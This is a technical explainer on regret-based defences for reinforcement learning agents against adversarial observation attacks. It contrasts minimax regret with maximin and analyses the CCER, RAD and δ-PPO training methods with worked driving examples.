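A policy can score better on this objective by earning more under attack or by earning less without one. As well as tying Slow with Stop, the objective therefore ranks Stop above Moderate, because Stop's gap is 0 and Moderate's is 5, even though Moderate earns more in both states. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, says it is close to universally accepted that a decision maker should not choose an action if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. Maximin and minimax regret may tie two such actions, but they never rank the inferior one higher.

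A small value gap shows that an attack makes little difference to a policy. It doesn't show that the policy is any good, so a defence that minimises the gap needs a separate term for return. One version of RAD has such a term. It maximises

V^π(z) − β · δ(z)

where β is a caution weight and CCER, a step-by-step approximation, stands in for the exact gap. Andam and colleagues' constrained methods also keep return in the objective, since they maximise it while limiting the gap.

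The role of β is easier to see with the exact gap under the strongest attacker. The expression then becomes

(1 − β) · V^π(z) + β · min over μ of V^{π,μ}(z)

which is the return to expect if that attacker is present for the whole episode with probability β and absent otherwise. On the road, Fast is best when β is below 0.4, Moderate between 0.4 and 0.8, and Slow above 0.8. At β = 1 the nominal return drops out and the objective is maximin. Above 1, a high nominal return counts against the policy. With the exact gap, then, regret-based training of this kind is a compromise between ordinary training and maximin, and β sets where the compromise falls.

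### The shortfall from the best policy

The older meaning of regret comes from statistics. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces the background to Abraham Wald, who proposed in 1939 that a statistician without reliable prior probabilities should choose the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. Leonard Savage changed what counts as a loss. According to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), he did so in a 1951 review of Wald's book of the previous year. Manski sets the two criteria side by side, with w(c, s) for the welfare that action c yields in state s:

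maximin: max over c of min over s of w(c, s)

minimax regret: min over c of max over s of [ max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ]

The term max over d of w(d, s) is the most anyone could achieve in state s, so regret is never negative, and it is zero for an action that is best in that state. The value gap, however, can be negative. If the car had observed another car ahead when the road was clear, the gap for Moderate would have been 3 − 8 = −5. The maximum gap over attackers is still at least zero, because an attacker can always leave the observation unchanged.

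Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, avoided the word "regret" because he found it too emotional. He also thought it wrongly suggested that people eventually learn how much better another choice would have been. An agent that drives slowly on a clear road may never learn that it could have gone faster. Savage preferred "loss", but Wald had used that word for negative income, so the terminology was already confused in the 1950s.

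In reinforcement learning, this kind of regret first became a planning objective for uncertain Markov decision processes. These consist of a set of possible environments that share states and actions but may differ in their rewards and transition probabilities. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of choosing medical treatments when patients respond differently for unknown reasons. With V*(M) for the best possible value in environment M, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, write the minimax regret policy as

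π_reg = argmin over π of max over M of [ V*(M) − V(M, π) ]

The benchmark may be a different policy for each M, so a single policy often has to compromise. Randomising sometimes gives a better compromise. In the road example, choosing Fast one time in five and Moderate otherwise lowers the largest expected shortfall from 2 to 1.6.

This objective is hard to optimise. An ordinary Markov decision process can be solved in polynomial time, but Lutz and colleagues prove that finding a single minimax regret policy is NP-hard, at least among deterministic policies without memory. Their experiments also show that much of the regret comes from having to compromise on one policy for every possible environment. When a planner could prepare several policies and choose between them after learning the true environment, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to near zero. In the road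 example, Fast and Slow together would give zero regret if the car knew which state it was in, but an observation attack takes away that knowledge.

A substitute that is easier to compute adds up the gap at each step between the best immediate reward available and the immediate reward of the action taken. Rigter and colleagues found that policies chosen using this substitute often had high regret over a whole episode, because it doesn't account for an action's later effects. CCER also adds up differences in immediate reward, but it compares the same action across neighbouring states rather than different actions in one state.

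### A second agent, or many episodes

In a large task nobody can compute the best policy for each case. Some methods that search for difficult training situations therefore train a second agent and use its return as the benchmark:

V(π_B, θ) − V(π_A, θ)

Here θ is the situation, π_A the policy under test and π_B the second agent's policy. The second agent can't do better than the best policy, so the measured regret never exceeds the true shortfall, apart from errors in estimating the two returns. If the second agent is poor, the measured regret may be far too low. If the second agent always drives Slow, Moderate has a measured regret of 1 with a car ahead, which is correct, but −4 on a clear road, where the true shortfall is 2.

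Online learning, the study of agents that have to earn reward while they learn, uses a benchmark that covers many episodes. If the agent plays policy π_k in episode k, and V_k is the value function for that episode, its regret after K episodes is

R_K = max over π of Σ V_k(π) − Σ V_k(π_k)

with both sums running from 1 to K. The benchmark is the best *single* policy in hindsight. Suppose the car makes ten drives, seven on clear roads and three with a car ahead, and always goes at Moderate speed. It earns 65. The best fixed choice, Fast, would have earned 70, so the regret is 5. The shortfalls from the best action on each drive add up to 17. An agent that somehow drove Fast on every clear road and Slow on the others would earn 82, giving it a regret of −12.

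Rigter and colleagues distinguish this total, which builds up over all of training, from the regret of a fixed policy in a single episode. A low total means the agent lost little while learning, but a guarantee that the total grows slowly gives little information about the worst case in any one episode.

### When regret and maximin agree

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, and that the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases. For instance, they agree when the best achievable return is the same in every case, because regret is then a constant minus the action's return, and minimizing the largest regret also maximizes the smallest return. Savage recalls that Wald regarded problems of this kind as typical, which helps explain why the difference attracted little attention at first.

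Minimax regret can also reduce to maximin under observation attacks. Suppose every episode starts in the same true state and each possible attacker replaces states with observations according to a fixed one-to-one rule. A policy built for that rule could reverse it, recover the true state and act as well as if there were no attack. The best achievable return is therefore the same against every such attacker. Since regret is the shortfall from that return, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is also the one with the highest worst-case return.

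Regret and maximin can differ when the agent's first observation fits several true states, some worse than others, as in the road example. They can also differ when some attackers destroy information by showing the agent the same observation in different states, because even the best response to those attackers may earn less. Whether regret is less cautious than maximin therefore depends on which cases are compared and what information the benchmark policy can use.

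### The case for regret

Maximin ranks actions only by their worst outcome, even when the agent can do nothing about that outcome. Suppose the road may also have a patch of invisible ice on which the car loses 5 whatever it does. Every action then has the same worst reward, −5, so maximin can't distinguish between them. Minimax regret still selects Moderate, because every action has a shortfall of zero on the ice. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in training. Maximin can fail when some situations allow only a low return, because those situations may determine the worst case whatever the agent has learned.

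This argument does not apply to the value gap. With the ice included, the gaps for Fast, Moderate, Slow and Stop are 15, 13, 9 and 6, so minimising the gap leads to Stop, the worst action on a clear road. Because the loss on the ice is the same for every action, an agent can reduce the gap only by earning less when the road is clear. Belaire and colleagues present regret as a well-studied objective and cite the work on uncertain Markov decision processes, but their definition lacks the property that made regret attractive in that work.

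Savage's main objection to maximin was that it can make a person ignore evidence. In his example, someone suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it has a return of −1 in either case. Using it has a return of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. If a free test were right 95% of the time, following it would give an expected return of −1.45 with a defective ladder. This is worse than −1, so a person using maximin would replace the ladder whatever the test showed. Always replacing the ladder has a maximum regret of 2, because using a sound ladder would have returned 1 instead of −1. Following the test has a maximum regret of only 0.45, so a person using minimax regret would make use of the test.

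Planning researchers have a more practical objection to choosing policies by their worst-case value. Rigter and colleagues cite earlier findings that policies chosen this way can perform poorly in most of the scenarios that might occur. Minimax regret penalises that poor performance if a better policy was available.

### The case against it

Because regret depends on the best alternative, adding an option can change the decision even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose the car gains a fifth action, Race, which earns 16 on a clear road and −10 with a car ahead. The benchmark for a clear road rises from 10 to 16. The largest shortfall is now 6 for Fast, 8 for Moderate and 14 for Race, so minimax regret switches from Moderate to Fast, even though the payoffs for those two actions haven't changed. Maximin still leads to Slow.

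Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes it as very widespread under minimax regret. Savage, who credited the objection to Herman Chernoff, compared it to a shopper who buys a duck instead of a chicken after hearing that the butcher also has geese. He accepted that minimax regret could not be identifying the best action, but defended it as a rule of thumb for situations in which nobody can say what "best" means. He thought it most acceptable when the largest loss it allows is small compared with what other choices risk.

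*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on a weaker condition that limits this problem. If a new option is not strictly the best in any state, adding it may lead to it being chosen, but cannot change which of the old options is preferred. Adding Race changes that preference because Race does better than every old option on a clear road. The same could happen with a trained agent if the designer allowed a more powerful benchmark policy that did much better in some cases than in others.

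Minimax regret can also lead to an action with a worse worst case. With a car ahead, Moderate earns 3 and Slow earns 4, but choosing Moderate avoids losing 6 on a clear road. If every reward on a clear road were ten times as large, minimax regret would lead to Fast, which earns the least of the four actions with a car ahead. This may be reasonable if the lower reward means a late arrival, but if it means a collision, a designer may want a guaranteed minimum however much return is lost elsewhere, and maximin is the more suitable objective.

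Neither criterion accounts for how likely the cases are. Savage imagines an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, the best choice is to pick a side by tossing a coin, although he expected his readers to consider a bet against obsolescence very sound. Similarly, if one apparently clear road in a hundred hides a car, Fast earns 9.9 on average and Moderate 7.95. But an attacker can partly control how often this happens, so figures from ordinary driving may be badly wrong under attack.

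## How does a regret-based defence train a policy?

RAD, Belaire and colleagues' regret-based defence, trains on Cumulative Contradictory Expected Regret (CCER) instead of computing the value gap. CCER is simpler and can be estimated from ordinary experience. RAD has three versions. RAD-DRN adapts DQN and works for agents with a small number of actions, while RAD-PPO adapts PPO. Both train without an attacker. RAD-CHT trains against a series of attackers, each built to beat earlier versions of the agent.

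### Why not minimise the value gap directly?

The stated goal is to minimise the largest value gap, V^π(z₀) − V^{π,μ}(z₀), that any attacker can cause. Belaire and colleagues give three reasons why training directly on this objective is impractical. First, there may be infinitely many attackers, and an agent trained against a few may not resist the rest. Second, the objective lacks *optimal substructure*, the property that the best plan for a whole episode contains the best plan for every remaining part of it. DQN and other methods based on a Bellman equation rely on this property. Third, a policy gradient for the value gap would require simulating a combinatorial number of perturbed episodes.

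Writing out one step shows what goes wrong with the recursion. The definition assumes that each attacker follows a fixed one-to-one rule, so every observation z has a single true state s behind it. If the agent takes action a, then

δ(z) = R(z, a) − R(s, a) + γ · ( E[V^π(z′)] − E[V^{π,μ}(z″)] )

Here z′ is the observation that would come next if z were the true state, and z″ is the one that comes next when the true state is s and the attacker perturbs the result. The two values inside the brackets belong to different observations, so their difference is not the regret at either one. The regret at one step therefore can't be calculated from the regret at the next.

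The other two reasons concern the amount of computation more than feasibility. For a given policy, only the strongest attacker matters, and SA-RL searches for that attacker. If the attacker is held fixed, the gradient of the value gap is the difference between two ordinary policy gradients, one from runs without an attack and one from runs with it. ATLA already estimates the second. A trainer could therefore minimise the gap approximately by training the attacker as a second learner, although the result would depend on how well the attacker was trained. CCER avoids this dependence and the extra computation because it doesn't train a second learner.

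### Adding up regret one step at a time

For a policy that takes action a after observation z, Belaire and colleagues define

CCER^π(z) = R(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of R(s, a) + γ · E[ CCER^π(z′) ]

The difference between the first two terms is the step regret, c(z, a), which is the largest immediate reward the agent could lose if the true state were one of the neighbours of z. The regret is called "contradictory" because the best action for the observed state may differ from the best action for the true one. The trainer adds the step regret at every step, whether or not an attacker has changed the observation.

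The next observation, z′, is drawn from the environment's response to action a in state z. In other words, CCER treats the observation as false when it calculates the reward at risk, but as true when it works out where the agent goes next. This removes the mismatch that blocked the recursion. The step regret and the next observation now depend only on z and a, so CCER is the expected discounted sum of costs in an ordinary Markov decision process. Its smallest achievable value for each action obeys a Bellman equation:

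D(z, a) = c(z, a) + γ · E[ min over a′ of D(z′, a′) ]

Belaire and colleagues prove that CCER has optimal substructure. Changing what the agent does from the next step onwards does not alter the regret at the current step or the probabilities of the next observation, so replacing the later part of a policy with one that minimises CCER over those steps can never increase the total CCER.

Because regret accumulates, the agent has a reason to avoid risky places before it reaches them. Belaire and colleagues give the example of a car that leaves other vehicles enough room to allow for errors in its distance sensors. Suppose a car can pass a truck closely or leave a wide gap, and either pass takes three steps. The close pass earns 1 per step, but each step has a neighbouring state in which the vehicles collide, for a reward of −5. The wide pass earns 0.8 per step, whatever the car's exact position.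 Ignoring discounting, CCER is 18 for the close pass and 0 for the wide one.

The same example shows that CCER can be far from the value gap. If a collision ends the drive, the worst possible return on the close pass is −5, compared with 3 without an attack, so the value gap is 8. CCER is more than twice as large because it counts a collision at every step. CCER can also be smaller than the gap when an attack does harm that doesn't affect the immediate reward. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the gap, and Belaire and colleagues don't prove a limit on how far apart the two can be.

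Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, prove one for a similar sum, which uses the agent's beliefs about the true state in place of the worst neighbour. The error is at most

γ · K · Ξ / (1 − γ)

where K is the highest value of any state. Ξ is a limit on the total variation distance between two distributions of the next observation: the one that would follow if the current observation were true, and the one that follows under attack. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K can be as high as 100, and the bound is then 9,900 · Ξ. Since the error cannot exceed 200 in any case, the bound is informative only if Ξ is below about 0.02. In a deterministic simulator, two different states usually lead to different next states, which puts the distance at 1.

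The theorem is more useful for showing that such a sum leaves out an attack's effect on where the agent goes. Belaire and colleagues, in their later paper, describe this effect as outside the defender's control. But how much it changes the return depends partly on the policy, because an agent can favour actions and places where a small mistake about its position makes little difference later.

### RAD-DRN: a network that predicts regret

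DRN stands for deep regret network. The network takes in an observation and outputs a predicted CCER for each action, and its training follows DQN closely:

1. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest predicted regret, and sometimes a random action so that it keeps exploring.
2. The environment returns a reward and the next observation. The trainer calculates the step regret and stores it with the observation, the action and the next observation.
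3. The trainer draws a random batch of stored steps. For each one it computes a target, c(z, a) + γ · min over a′ of D(z′, a′), using an older copy of the network to keep the target stable. If the episode ended at that step, the target is c(z, a) alone.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between prediction and target, and updates the older copy at regular intervals.

Unlike DQN, the method uses regret instead of reward and takes a minimum instead of a maximum. Training uses unperturbed observations, so each observation is the true state and the next one follows from it. The data therefore match CCER's assumption about transitions exactly.

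Minimising regret alone can teach an agent to end episodes early. Step regret is never negative, so the agent can lower its total by, for example, letting a simulated robot fall over, unless the ending itself carries a large regret. A constant bonus for each step survived would not prevent this, because the bonus appears in both rewards and cancels out. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that RAD-DRN can lower nominal return, especially in tasks where few states are risky.

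Their remedy uses two more networks. One is an ordinary DQN, trained to maximise return. The other is a selector, trained for 500 episodes without an attack to maximise

V^π(z) − β · CCER^π(z)

At each step, the selector chooses either the action with the highest Q-value or the action with the lowest predicted regret. Belaire and colleagues intend the selector to follow the DQN where neighbouring states are similar and the regret network where they differ sharply. They don't report the value of the caution weight β.

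### What the mixture rewards

A short derivation, which is not in Belaire and colleagues' paper, shows what this objective amounts to. For a fixed policy, V^π and CCER^π are sums over the same sequence of observations and actions, with the same probabilities. They can therefore be combined one step at a time:

V^π(z) − β · CCER^π(z) = E[ Σ γ^t · ( R(z_t, a_t) − β · c(z_t, a_t) ) ]

Substituting the definition of c turns the expression inside the sum into a new reward:

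r_β(z, a) = (1 − β) · R(z, a) + β · min over s in N(z) of R(s, a)

The mixture is thus the policy's value in an ordinary problem with reward r_β, which is the usual reward at β = 0 and the worst immediate reward in the neighbourhood at β = 1.

The road example lasts only one step, so CCER there equals the value gap and β has the same effect as before. At β = 0.5 the best action is Moderate, with a value of 5.5 compared with 5 for Fast, and at β = 1 the best action is Slow.

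RAD-DRN's selector, however, could never choose Moderate, because it considers only the top action from each network. The DQN ranks Fast highest, while Slow and Stop tie for lowest regret in the regret network. If the regret network outputs Slow, the selector picks Fast at β = 0.5 and switches to Slow only when β rises above 0.6. The selector therefore excludes any action that is best on neither measure, even if it is a good compromise. A single DQN trained on r_β could choose Moderate without the selector or the separate regret network.

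The derivation also shows that RAD is pessimistic about the immediate reward but not about where an action leads. After each step, the calculation continues from the observed state as if the observation were true. CCER counts a danger only if it lies in the neighbourhood of a state on the agent's unattacked path, so it can miss losses caused by an attacker that gradually moves the agent off that path. WocaR's worst-case critic instead takes the immediate reward at face value but counts the harm an attacker can do later.

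This also explains why RAD's problem is much easier to solve than the original one. With the reward r_β, unlike under the strongest attacker, there is always a stationary policy that is best in every state, at least when there are finitely many states and actions. However, that policy may offer no protection. In the earlier example of two neighbouring states, where left gives a reward of 1 in A and right gives a reward of 1 in B, each action's worst immediate reward is 0, so r_β is (1 − β) times the usual reward. For any β below 1, the best policy is then to act as if the observation were correct, which an attacker can exploit by swapping the observations of A and B. Tossing a coin would be safer, but CCER doesn't reflect this because it takes the minimum separately for each action, as if the true state could change after the coin had landed.

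Without the return term, the policy with the lowest CCER goes right in A and left in B, because an action that earns nothing leaves no reward to lose.

### RAD-PPO: regret as an advantage

For RAD-PPO, Belaire and colleagues define the regret of a policy at z as the average of its regret for each action, weighted by how likely the policy is to take that action. They then derive the gradient

∇CCER^π(z₀) = E[ CCER^π(z, a) · ∇ log π(a | z) ]

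The defence trains the policy with the standard policy gradient, using regret in place of return. The usual derivation still holds because the step regret depends on the observation and action but not on the network's weights.

PPO increases the probability of actions with a positive advantage, whereas high regret is bad, so the method reverses the sign:

A_CCER(z, a) = −[ CCER^π(z, a) − CCER^π(z) ]

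If an action has a regret of 2 and the policy's average regret is 5, the action's advantage is +3, so the update makes it more likely. The cap on how far one update can usefully move the policy stays the same.

The published equations for RAD-PPO contain no term for return. In the road example, an agent that began equally likely to choose each action would have an average regret of 3.75. The advantages would be −6.25 for Fast, −1.25 for Moderate and +3.75 for both Slow and Stop, so training would not favour Slow over Stop. Yet RAD-PPO reached the maximum score in Pong when it was not under attack, and minimising regret alone would not reward an agent for winning points. Training must therefore have included the ordinary reward in some form. A related algorithm in the later paper by Belaire and colleagues includes it explicitly, by subtracting a weighted estimate of future error from PPO's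 usual advantage. RAD-PPO may have worked in a similar way.

A second problem is Pong's sparse rewards. They arrive only when a player wins a point, so the step regret is almost always zero and the network has little to learn from. Belaire and colleagues observed that RAD-DRN did worse when rewards were sparse or mostly alike, while RAD-PPO did not. They attributed the difference to PPO being better than value-based methods. But an undefended PPO agent lost nearly every point in Pong under the same attacks, so PPO alone can't explain RAD-PPO's robustness.

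### RAD-CHT: levels of attacker and defender

RAD-CHT is based on cognitive hierarchy theory, a model from game theory in which each player assumes that the others reason less deeply. At level 0, both the agent and the attacker act at random. At level 1, the agent learns to minimise its regret against the random attacker, while a new attacker learns to minimise the random agent's return. Each later level trains a new agent and a new attacker against a mixture of the opponents from all earlier levels.

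The mixture at level k uses Poisson weights. With λ = k − 1, an opponent from level i gets a weight proportional to

λ^i · e^(−λ) / i!

for i from 0 to k − 1. At level 2, the two earlier opponents count equally. At level 3, the weights are 0.2 for level 0 and 0.4 each for levels 1 and 2. The two highest levels always have equal weights, and the random opponent matters less and less.

The agent's step regret now depends on these particular attackers. If s⁽ⁱ⁾ is the true state when the attacker from level i shows the agent z, the step regret is

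R(z, a) − Σ P(i) · R(s⁽ⁱ⁾, a)

RAD-CHT replaces the worst neighbour with a weighted average over its attackers. If attackers with a combined weight of 0.4 hide a car on the road and the others leave the observation unchanged, driving Fast has a regret of 4, compared with 10 under ordinary CCER. RAD-CHT is therefore less cautious about attacks that none of its attackers has found. The step regret can also be negative if the attackers make a situation look worse than it is.

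The first levels may contribute little. An agent that acts at random ignores its observations, so no perturbation can lower its return, and the level-1 attacker can't learn anything useful from it. The level-2 attacker is the first with a useful target, because it trains partly against the level-1 agent. This suggests that no agent below level 3 trains against a purposeful attacker.

The attackers can be trained with PPO to reduce the agent's return over the whole episode, so they can learn attacks that take many steps to do harm, but the agent's regret still compares immediate rewards. Keeping every earlier attacker in the mixture should make the agent less likely to forget how to resist one, a risk in ATLA's alternating training. But training requires holding the models for all levels in memory at once, which is why Belaire and colleagues left RAD-CHT out of their Atari experiments.

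### From the equations to a working program

A simulator returns a reward for the state it is in, but CCER also needs the rewards that the same action would have earned in every neighbouring state. The longer version of the paper, *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), describes an implementation that approximates these rewards by sampling 10 states within a radius of 3/255 of the observation. Belaire and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 samples and judged 10 sufficient without a noticeable loss of speed. RAD-PPO adds a network, built like a DQN, to estimate the minimum reward.

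The lowest reward among ten samples can't be lower than the true minimum, so sampling tends to understate the regret. Suppose the harmful states fill 1% of a neighbourhood and are all equally bad. Ten random samples include at least one of them about 10% of the time, so on average the network would learn roughly a tenth of the true step regret. A gradient-based attacker searches for those states rather than sampling at random.

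Sampling suits some observations better than others. In the driving tasks, the features are positions, speeds and headings, so a sampled neighbour usually describes a possible traffic situation with its own reward. Adding faint noise to an Atari frame produces an image the game would never show, so the game has no reward for it and the estimate depends on how the network generalises. Continuous motor commands for robots pose another difficulty because a DQN has one output per action, and the paper does not explain how the extra network handles them.

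Belaire and colleagues report that changing the training radius to 2/255 or 5/255 made little difference to final performance. The method may be insensitive to the radius. Or rewards may hardly vary within such small neighbourhoods, in which case the regret term would add little to training. Their tests with the Maximal Action Difference attack used a budget of 0.15, about 13 times the standard training radius.

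The networks are small. RAD-DRN has one hidden layer of 64 units for the driving tasks and three convolutional layers for images, the same design as in the RADIAL and WocaR implementations. RAD-PPO has two layers of 256 units when the observations are not images, and it uses the default learning settings of Stable-Baselines3, a public library of reinforcement learning algorithms.

The reported training lengths are harder to interpret. Training took 1,000 episodes, or 3 million frames, on Atari and 200,000 frames on the simulated robots. For the driving tasks, the paper gives 3,000 episodes but only 10,000 frames, which would mean about three frames per episode. It also says the released models used WocaR's settings, with around 2 million frames. Belaire and colleagues claim elsewhere that RAD-PPO needs less than 40% of the 2 million frames that PA-ATLA needed on HalfCheetah. That claim is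 consistent with the 200,000 frames reported for the simulated robots, but not with the roughly 2 million used for the released models.

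## Can the agent use what it infers about the attacker?

RAD judges every action by the worst state in the neighbourhood, whatever the attacker is likely to do. An agent that could work out which state it was probably in could be less cautious. Under attack, the agent faces a partially observable problem because it no longer knows its true state, and the probability of each possible state depends on how the attacker picks false observations.

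In their later paper, Belaire and colleagues build assumptions about the attacker into training by guessing which states it would want to hide. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, instead use a method called Protected, which prepares several policies and learns during deployment which works best against the attacker it meets.

### Beliefs about the true state

The standard tool for partial observability is a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state the agent might be in. After taking action a and receiving observation z, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

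b′(s′) ∝ P(z | s′) · Σ over s of T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. T gives the environment's transition probabilities, and P(z | s′) is the chance of observing z when the true state is s′.

Usually P describes a sensor and an engineer can measure it, but under attack P is the attacker's policy. Suppose one road in ten has a car ahead, and the agent sees a clear road. If the attacker hides every car, the agent should assign a 10% probability to a car being there. If the attacker hides half of them, the probability is about 5%, and with no attacker it is zero.

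This calculation needs an attacker with a fixed rule. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the usual attacks meet that condition, because they depend only on the current state and on a network whose weights no longer change. But the defender doesn't know the rule. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, add that the rule also keeps changing during training if the attacker adapts to the agent. (They are not the Sun and Zheng who developed PA-AD.)

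In their own method, the belief is a set of possible states, which the agent narrows using the attack budget and the dynamics, without guessing the attacker's rule. Suppose a robot in a corridor observes that it is in cell 5, and the attacker can shift its apparent position by one cell. The true cell is 4, 5 or 6. The robot moves one cell to the right, so it is now in 5, 6 or 7. If it observes cell 5 again, its true cell must also be 4, 5 or 6, which leaves only 5 and 6. The agent then picks the action whose lowest Q-value over the remaining states is highest.

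This reasoning doesn't depend on what the attacker prefers, but it does require knowing ε, since a budget set too low could rule out the true state. The sets are also too hard to compute in large continuous environments, so Sun and Zheng replace them there with a recurrent network that keeps several weighted guesses about the state. They train the network on runs in which both the agent and the attacker act at random, but a purposeful attacker may produce quite different sequences of observations. Sun and Zheng leave open how to build a strong attacker that exploits or manipulates the agent's belief.

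### Adversarial Counterfactual Error

Belaire and colleagues use beliefs to redefine the value gap. Their Adversarial Counterfactual Error, or ACoE, is

ACoE = V(z) − U(b)

V(z) is the policy's value if the observation z is true and nobody attacks. U(b) is the same policy's value under attack, averaged over the states in the belief b. ACoE is the gap between them, V(z) − U(b). In the road example, if the agent believes there is a 10% chance of a hidden car, driving Fast has V = 10 and U = 9, so its ACoE is 1. If the agent assumed the car was there, the gap would be 10.

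Like the exact value gap, ACoE is hard to minimise directly, so training uses a cumulative version, C-ACoE:

C-ACoE(z, b) = R(z, a) − R(b, a) + γ · E[ C-ACoE(z′, b′) ]

Here R(b, a) is the immediate reward of action a, averaged over the belief. The formula closely resembles CCER, but it averages over the belief instead of using the worst neighbour.

Computing the belief b properly requires the transition probabilities and the whole history of observations. A model-free method lacks the transition probabilities and has no efficient way to process long histories, so Belaire and colleagues let the belief depend only on the current observation. With this belief held fixed, the minimum achievable C-ACoE obeys a Bellman equation, so DQN and PPO can minimise C-ACoE.

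### Two rules for guessing the true state

Both rules are based on the idea that an attack does harm by changing the agent's behaviour. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which is zero when two distributions over actions are identical and has no upper limit.

Adversary-Aware Belief Estimation (A2B) gives more weight to a candidate state s if the agent would behave very differently there:

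b(s) ∝ exp( D_KL( π(s) ‖ π(z) ) )

Adversary-Attack-Aware Belief Estimation (A3B) also takes account of the attacker's alternatives. For each candidate it runs a 50-step PGD search for the most disruptive observation, ν(s), that an attacker could have shown instead. The weight depends on a ratio:

b(s) ∝ exp( D_KL( π(z) ‖ π(s) ) / D_KL( π(ν(s)) ‖ π(s) ) )

A ratio near 1 means z is about as disruptive as anything the attacker could have shown from s. A ratio near 0 means the attacker would have passed up a much stronger attack, so s is a less plausible explanation for the observation.

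For example, suppose a driving agent brakes with probability 0.5 at the observation it receives. The true state may be the observed one or one of its neighbours, X and Y. If the true state is X, no false observation would have disrupted the agent more than the one it received. If it is Y, the attacker could have shown an observation at which the agent brakes with probability only 0.05.

| Candidate true state | Chance of braking there | A2B belief | A3B ratio | A3B belief |
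|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observed state | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.20 |
| X | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

A2B favours Y, where the agent's normal behaviour differs most from its behaviour in the observed state. A3B favours X, because an attacker at Y would have had a better option. If driving on earns 1 in the observed state and at X, but causes a collision worth −5 at Y, its step error is 2.4 under A2B, 1.5 under A3B and 6 under CCER.

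A3B's discount on Y is justified only if the attacker behaves as expected. An attacker that cared about collisions rather than the size of the change in behaviour might well show the agent this observation at Y. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's beliefs rely on the divergence accurately measuring an attack's strength. They report that divergence worked better than the alternatives they tried, including the distance between states and the minimum reward.

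The formulas have two further consequences that the paper doesn't discuss. The observed state always gets the lowest possible weight, because its divergence from itself is zero, so neither rule includes a prior probability that nobody is attacking. Belaire and colleagues criticise game-theoretic defences for assuming that an attacker is always present, but the beliefs in their own method are also biased towards an attack, and only the weight on the error term in training offsets this bias.

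A3B also spreads its belief almost evenly across the candidates. If the PGD search finds the strongest attack, every ratio lies between 0 and 1, so no candidate can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. With ten candidates, each gets between about 4% and 23% of the belief, however plausible it is. A dangerous region that fills 1% of the neighbourhood gets less than 3%, even if that is where an attacker would want the agent to be.

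In a test on HalfCheetah, training with 2 sampled neighbours surprisingly gave almost the same return under the Maximal Action Difference attack (MAD) as training with 10 (4,981 versus 4,986). Belaire and colleagues attribute this to the exponential weighting, which they say favours extreme values. That could be true of A2B, whose exponents have no upper limit, but the scores in this test match those of A3B. A simpler explanation is that A3B comes close to taking a plain average, which a small sample can estimate without the systematic error that affects estimates of a minimum.

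### Training with δ-PPO

The algorithm that puts these beliefs to work is δ-PPO, named after the symbol δ that Belaire and colleagues use for C-ACoE. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records observations, actions and rewards.
2. At each step, the trainer samples neighbours of the observation, usually 10, and assigns them beliefs by A2B or A3B.
3. It calculates the step error, R(z, a) − R(b, a), and adds up the discounted errors from that step to the end of the run. This sum is δ̂.
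4. It estimates the ordinary advantage Â and combines the two as Â − λ · δ̂.
5. PPO updates the policy with this combined advantage.
6. The trainer adjusts one network to predict returns and another to predict C-ACoE.

Unlike RAD-PPO, δ-PPO subtracts the raw sum of errors, because Belaire and colleagues found that an advantage-like version brought no improvement. For agents with a short list of actions, a companion algorithm, δ-DQN, learns Q-values and errors in separate networks and picks the action with the highest Q(z, a) − λ · δ(z, a). Unlike RAD-DRN's selector, δ-DQN can choose a compromise action that has neither the highest Q-value nor the lowest error.

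The beliefs exist only during training. Once deployed, the agent chooses each action from its current observation alone, so it behaves the same way whether its earlier observations were plausible or absurd. It infers nothing about the attacker it faces, although it has learned to allow for a hypothetical one.

How much it allows for an attacker depends on λ, which is 0.2 in the main experiments. With the belief held fixed, maximising V − λ · C-ACoE is the same as maximising an ordinary return with the reward

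(1 − λ) · R(z, a) + λ · R(b, a)

At λ = 0.2, the observation keeps 80% of the weight however doubtful it is. In the road example, an agent that was certain of a hidden car would still drive Fast, because Fast scores 8 on this measure and Moderate scores 7. Belaire and colleagues note that earlier defences also set their robustness weight to 0.2, but those weights multiply different quantities, so their use of 0.2 is no reason to expect it to suit this method.

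Their test of λ on HalfCheetah shows what a higher weight does:

| λ | Return, no attack | Return under MAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,620 | 4,897 | 723 |
| 0.2 | 5,538 | 4,986 | 552 |
| 0.3 | 4,994 | 4,731 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 4,286 | 4,021 | 265 |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 halves the difference, but the agent earns less in both conditions, which is a known risk of minimising a value gap. An undefended PPO agent earned only 1,491 under MAD, so nearly all of the improvement is already present at λ = 0.1. The test has no run at λ = 0 with otherwise identical settings, so it doesn't show how much of that improvement comes from the error term.

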